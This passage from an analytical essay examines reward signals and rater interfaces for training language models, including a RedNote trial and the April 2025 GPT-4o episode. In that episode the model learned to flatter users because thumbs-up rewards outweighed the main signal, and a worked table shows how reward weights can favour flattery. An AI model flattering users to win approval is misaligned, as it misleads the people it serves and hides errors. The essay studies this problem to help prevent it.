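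The multiplied reward scored higher than a weighted sum on six of seven groups of criteria, including avoiding invented facts (0.984 compared with 0.971) and using evidence (0.709 compared with 0.586). The system's own automated judges gave these scores, so they mainly show that the model learned what those judges reward. Human experts who compared answers to 1,000 queries also preferred the new model to the alternatives.

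The project also guards against raters deferring to the automated judge. One group sees only the query and the answer. Another also sees the judge's reasoning and sources, which can help them find a well-hidden error but can also persuade them to accept a mistake. When the groups disagree, senior experts decide. This costs more than showing everyone the same screen, but it keeps one set of labels free of the judge's influence and focuses the experts' time on the items where that influence may matter.

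In a live trial on RedNote, the share of searches in which users spent more than five seconds on the answer rose by 1.03%, and the rate at which they immediately searched again fell by 2.81%. The comparison was with a model that had not gone through this reward-based training, so the trial shows that the whole system worked, but not whether scoring first, separating the criteria or using two groups of raters contributed anything. Nobody tested the opposite order.

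### A flattering model that passed its tests

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a harder test for better interfaces, because OpenAI had several kinds of feedback and still released a model that flattered its users. OpenAI believes that its changes, including an added reward for thumbs-up clicks, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

That can happen without any change in users' behavior. Suppose a plain answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on clicks.

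| | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Clicks count for 10% of the reward** | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| **Clicks count for 40% of the reward** | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Both rows use the same labels, but training favors the plain answer in the first row and the flattering answer in the second. The weight given to a label can therefore matter as much as the interface used to collect it.

This update did well in OpenAI's trial with a small group of users, and OpenAI looks at side-by-side preferences in these trials as well as thumbs and patterns of use. That makes it hard to blame the one-answer display and recommend comparisons. OpenAI hasn't published the separate results, so the flattering model may have done worse in the comparisons than in the other measures. But the episode doesn't support the hope, suggested by Li and Hsee's experiments, that showing a plainer answer alongside would be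 enough to make people reject flattery. Users have no duty to apply anyone's standard, and many may have liked the flattering answer better even after seeing both.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. The in-house experts who try out each model before release knew the document best, and some of them said this model felt slightly off. That is modest evidence for training raters, since the experts noticed something that did not show up in the numbers. But nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no formal test for flattery.

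OpenAI then gave the good results from users more weight than the experts' unease, a decision it later called wrong. A better feedback form would have helped only if the company had been willing to act on the answers.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A rater can't see what months of agreement do to someone, whether judging one reply or comparing two. But OpenAI completed this release on a Friday and by Sunday could already see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. The earlier trial had probably contained some of the same evidence, but its measures weren't designed to detect it.

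Most of the remedies OpenAI announced do not change the rating screen. The company added tests for flattery, planned an optional trial phase for users to give direct feedback, and said that problems with a model's behavior could stop a release even when user trials look good.
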